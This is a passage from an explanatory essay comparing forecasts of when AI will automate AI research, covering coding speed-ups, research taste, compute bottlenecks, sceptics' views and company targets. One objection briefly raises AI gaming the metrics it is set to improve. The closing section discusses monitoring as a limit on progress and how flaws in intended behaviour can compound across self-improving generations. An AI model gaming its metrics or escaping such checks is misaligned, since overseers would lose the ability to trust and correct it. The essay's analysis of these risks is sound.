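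The second of those estimates has the weakest support. The group based it on how quickly AI had moved through the range of human performance on other measures, and research taste may not progress the same way. According to the AI Futures Project, two of the forecasters used faster rates in August 2026 after seeing unpublished results from P-Zero Research. In those preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste, but only on tasks with checkable answers. On METR's evaluation-design task, which has no such answers, models still produced nothing METR would use.

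Davidson and Houlden, in a model for the research organisation Forethought, start from the rate at which the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen. They then raise their estimate because better software also improves what a company can do with the compute it has. This method uses firmer data than an estimate of taste does, but companies were adding staff and chips throughout the period, so we can't tell from the trend what extra labour alone would have achieved.

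Earlier models estimated how much compute it would take to automate each of many research tasks. The AI Futures Project reports that one of these, Epoch AI's GATE, predicts artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do almost everything people can) in 2034 with its median settings. Davidson's first model predicted it in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and updating the model moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Neither group claims its model describes the period after full automation well.

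### A model that automates coding first

The AI Futures Project's model treats coding and research taste as separate skills, and predicts that AI will master coding first. Its first milestone is the automated coder, reached when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is the superhuman AI researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this as an AI that a company would rather have with no human researchers than have the best human researchers with no AI.

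Taste matters increasingly between the two milestones. Once agents write all the code, a company soon has more experiments ready to run than chips to run them on. Faster coding then adds little, but better-chosen experiments yield more per hour of chip time. The forecasters estimate that the best researchers get about four times as much from an experiment as median ones do. In the earlier example with an elasticity of ½, tenfold labour raised output 1.8 times. If each experiment also became four times as valuable, output would rise 7.3 times, far above the limit of 2 for labour alone.

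In the model, AI replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own. The team's average taste therefore rises slowly while AI is replacing the weakest researchers, and much faster once everyone relies on AI's judgment.

To predict when coding will be automated, the August version mainly extrapolates the coding speed-up. It takes the speed-up minus 1, so that no effect counts as zero, and assumes that this quantity keeps doubling at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put the current speed-up at 2, the doubling time at five months and the speed-up of an automated coder at 20. The quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Other plausible starting points give quite different dates:

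| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time | Speed-up reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | 5 months | April 2030 |
| 2, Kokotajlo's estimate | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in spring | 3.5 months | May 2027 |

The doubling time comes largely from two surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That rise implies a doubling time of about two months, which the forecasters lengthened to 3.5 because Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues. The two surveys aren't strictly comparable, because the first covered only the heaviest users of Claude Code and reported a median, while the second reported a geometric mean.

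The AI Futures Project argues that employees' optimism wouldn't affect the trend much unless it was growing. But dividing both figures by 1.5, the amount by which METR's developers overestimated their speed with AI, gives 0.83 and 2.7. The first means that AI slowed people down, so the gain from AI starts below zero and has no doubling time. The method therefore depends heavily on the early surveys, taken when the effect of AI was small and hardest to measure.

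An earlier version of the model relied on METR's time horizons instead. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises that version for depending too much on whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier than the last. Changing that setting could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model avoids this problem, but it treats coding and research taste as a single skill. If taste improves more slowly than coding, the predicted date for automating both could be too early.

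The August version gives the most weight to the coding speed-up but still uses time horizons and company revenue as alternatives. The three methods gave similar dates, which is only mildly reassuring because the same people chose the settings for all three and admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

### Five years later, then sooner again

The group's forecasts have moved a long way in both directions. With median settings, the *AI 2027* model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the model that replaced it in December 2025 predicted one in December 2031. About two of the five extra years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. Part of that change fixed a bug, and part accounted for the growing difficulty of finding improvements, which the old model had ignored. Another year came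 from including compute for experiments, which the old model had also left out. The adjustments that moved the date were largely those that Amdahl's law and the labour-and-compute formula would suggest.

The dates then got earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November the group forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development. The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast, and even their most aggressive forecast in August had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large effect by November. They then tried several methods:

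| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's R&D tasks that AI leads or does alone | Late 2027 |
| Extend the labour gain that staff report | Mid-2028 |

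These methods agree more closely than their evidence justifies, because they all rely on METR's assessment or Anthropic's own figures. A model that gave the actual outcome less than a 4 per cent chance also needs correcting, and removing the runs that didn't match that outcome doesn't show that the remaining runs have the right structure. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion.

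A speed-up of 1.7, however, would be strong evidence that compute is a less severe bottleneck than the example with an elasticity of ½ assumes. If efficiency gains used to account for half of all progress, research output must have risen 2.4 times, and no amount of extra labour could achieve that in the example. A speed-up of 1.3, the low end of METR's range, would be consistent with a bottleneck that severe. It needs only 1.6 times the research output, which an elasticity of ½ permits if labour rises fourfold, the gain Anthropic's staff reported in March.

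Even an AI with perfect taste faces another delay, because a better training method has no effect on AI's abilities until a company trains a model with it. The August version of the forecasting model added these training runs, which made very fast acceleration less likely. One of its forecasters, Brendan Halstead, also allowed for steps that nobody had thought to include. In about a quarter of the simulations, chosen at random, he set a minimum of six months between the automated coder and AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

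### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Lambert accepts that AI is already improving itself, but calls the process "lossy". In Interconnects, he writes that recursive self-improvement depends on three assumptions: the loop is closed, so that models can produce better models; it amplifies itself, so that each model brings a bigger improvement than the last; and it keeps running without friction eroding the gains. Lambert thinks all three fail as models become more complicated. He borrows the idea of a "complexity brake" from the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

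His doubts about work on a single number concern the first assumption, and his point about parallel agents concerns the second. A data centre might run 10,000 agents, but they are copies of similar models and tend to propose similar solutions. In the formula for research output, ten agents supply ten times the labour of one. If overlap limited ten times as many agents to 3.2 times as much useful work, output would rise by a factor of 1.8 instead of 3.2, even with an elasticity of 1. Nobody has measured this loss at an AI company, and it could shrink if developers trained agents to approach problems in different ways.

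The third source of friction is competition for resources. AI companies have to divide compute between customers and research, and then among research projects. Lambert doesn't expect leaders to let AI models run unsupervised experiments on billions of dollars' worth of chips. He thinks this by itself would slow progress only slightly, but considers it a strong reason to doubt that AI will run the whole process alone.

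Lambert thinks the work left after AI coding is mostly intuition and managing complexity, and that the best few researchers will remain the bottleneck. He sees no obvious next step once AI has taken over engineering and routine experiments, because new paradigms such as reasoning models did not come from steady optimisation. His forecast allows for a large speed-up, and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled would fit it well if the new trend turns out to be a steeper straight line.

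### Narayanan and the work between tasks

An Anthropic chart shows the share of the company's R&D work led by AI rising from under 1 per cent in February to more than 26 per cent by August 2026. In response, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who often criticises inflated claims about AI, warns that delegating tasks isn't the same as automating them, and that automating tasks doesn't automate the whole process or necessarily speed up progress. He argues that once people understand a job well enough to specify it, they can hand it to AI, but they still have to connect those jobs, which is essential work that is hard to formalise.

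He cites software engineering as a precedent. A year earlier, he writes, many people thought that once AI wrote nearly all the code, software output would explode and engineers would become obsolete. AI now writes nearly all the code on many teams, but they still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that users are better off. CircleCI's delivery records are consistent with this.

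Narayanan also mentions a "production-progress paradox", in which individual scientists become more productive while science as a whole slows down. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas. He thinks it is too early to tell whether this will affect AI companies.

This view is the closest to Brooks's, but it doesn't include an estimate of how much work remains for people. If their share is 5 per cent, in line with Anthropic's single-digit estimate, Amdahl's law allows labour to go up to 20 times as far. At that limit, the extra labour would multiply research output by 4.5 with an elasticity of 1 and by 1.9 with an elasticity of ½. So people could remain essential while research became several times faster. Anthropic claims that, even if Claude never acquires good research taste, a conservative reading of the evidence implies "compounding acceleration".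 But with a fixed human share, the gain from extra labour approaches a ceiling, so the acceleration can keep compounding only if that share keeps shrinking or something else, such as compute, keeps growing.

### Erdil and Patel on what can be automated

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation much later, with a median of 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation with Kokotajlo published by Patel (2026), he said the main disagreement was about the feedback condition. An explosion would require AI to keep getting more out of a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of data, apart from data it generates itself, until efficiency had improved by many powers of ten. Erdil thinks the evidence for that is too weak to put its chance above 10 to 20 per cent over the next three years.

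Erdil argues that even if AI can code and has good taste, a company could still lack chips and real-world data, so the argument doesn't depend on AI's judgment always falling short. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent, and expects weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear quickly once AI automates the research on fixing them. Their views are closer than their dates suggest. Both think the chance is high enough to need serious planning, and Erdil expects that within a year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop.

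The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, by contrast, has shortened his forecast. Earlier in 2026, he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

The main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024 models could barely solve high-school competition problems, and by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in the field, in 88 hours. Toby Ord objects that proving theorems is only part of mathematics, and that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. Mathematicians want theorems partly for the understanding they bring,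 but an AI company mainly wants to know whether a method makes its models better. A long series of solved but unexciting problems would therefore be worth more in AI research than in mathematics.

Patel also cites the Transformer, which was published in 2017, after many researchers had already recognised the value of attention, the mechanism it is built on. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier by combining existing ideas. If so, even this famous breakthrough came partly from persistent search across neighbouring fields, which AI already does very well. However, the right combination is easier to spot once we know which one succeeded. A fairer test would give a model only the research available in 2015 and see whether it chose to pursue the Transformer over the other possible combinations.

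The reader Cindy Wu raised an objection similar to Brooks's argument. Somebody has to define a metric before it can be improved, and Wu thinks that most of the work is turning fuzzy goals into measures that AI can't game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as pretraining loss on unseen text. Others could be how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

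This answer is somewhat persuasive because a good test of general ability could guide thousands of experiments, while every company's payroll needs its own rules. People would therefore have to write far fewer specifications. Patel adds that methods invented for one purpose often prove useful for many, as the Transformer did after its success in translation. But loss isn't a complete specification of a better model, since GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss and very different capability scores. A company that gave agents only Patel's measures would still have to find out what those measures left out.

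### What the companies expect

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human involvement. OpenAI says it has already built a research intern, but the intern needs well-defined tasks. The company is therefore assuming that within about a year and a half it can automate much of the choice of what to investigate. The date is more a target than a forecast, because OpenAI has published no calculation behind it.

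Clark estimates at least a 60 per cent chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He thinks AI can already automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering, but isn't sure how much of the research it can do. His forecast depends on AI being able to make progress without radical new ideas. He expects the first demonstration to use a model well below the frontier, where a failed training run costs much less.

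Company leaders' recent forecasting record is fairly good, although they have an interest in sounding optimistic. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Experts, the public and people with outstanding records in geopolitical forecasting mostly expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months ahead tended to happen in six to 18 months. Multiplying OpenAI's 18-month timeline for an automated researcher by the same factor of one to three gives a date between March 2028 and March 2031. This range is rough because the record covers a short period, and success at predicting test scores may not carry over to predicting when AI can choose good research questions.

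The companies also expect the work of checking AI systems to grow as AI takes over the rest. Pachocki predicts that confidence in monitoring will increasingly limit AI progress, because people have to know whether a system is doing what they intended before they let it go further. Clark argues that a small flaw matters more in a loop because errors can compound. A training method that preserved the intended behaviour with 99.9 per cent accuracy in each generation would then be only about 61 per cent accurate after 500 generations. The research formula's measures of labour and compute leave out the time people need to find such errors, so a company that waited for those checks would move more slowly than the formula predicts.
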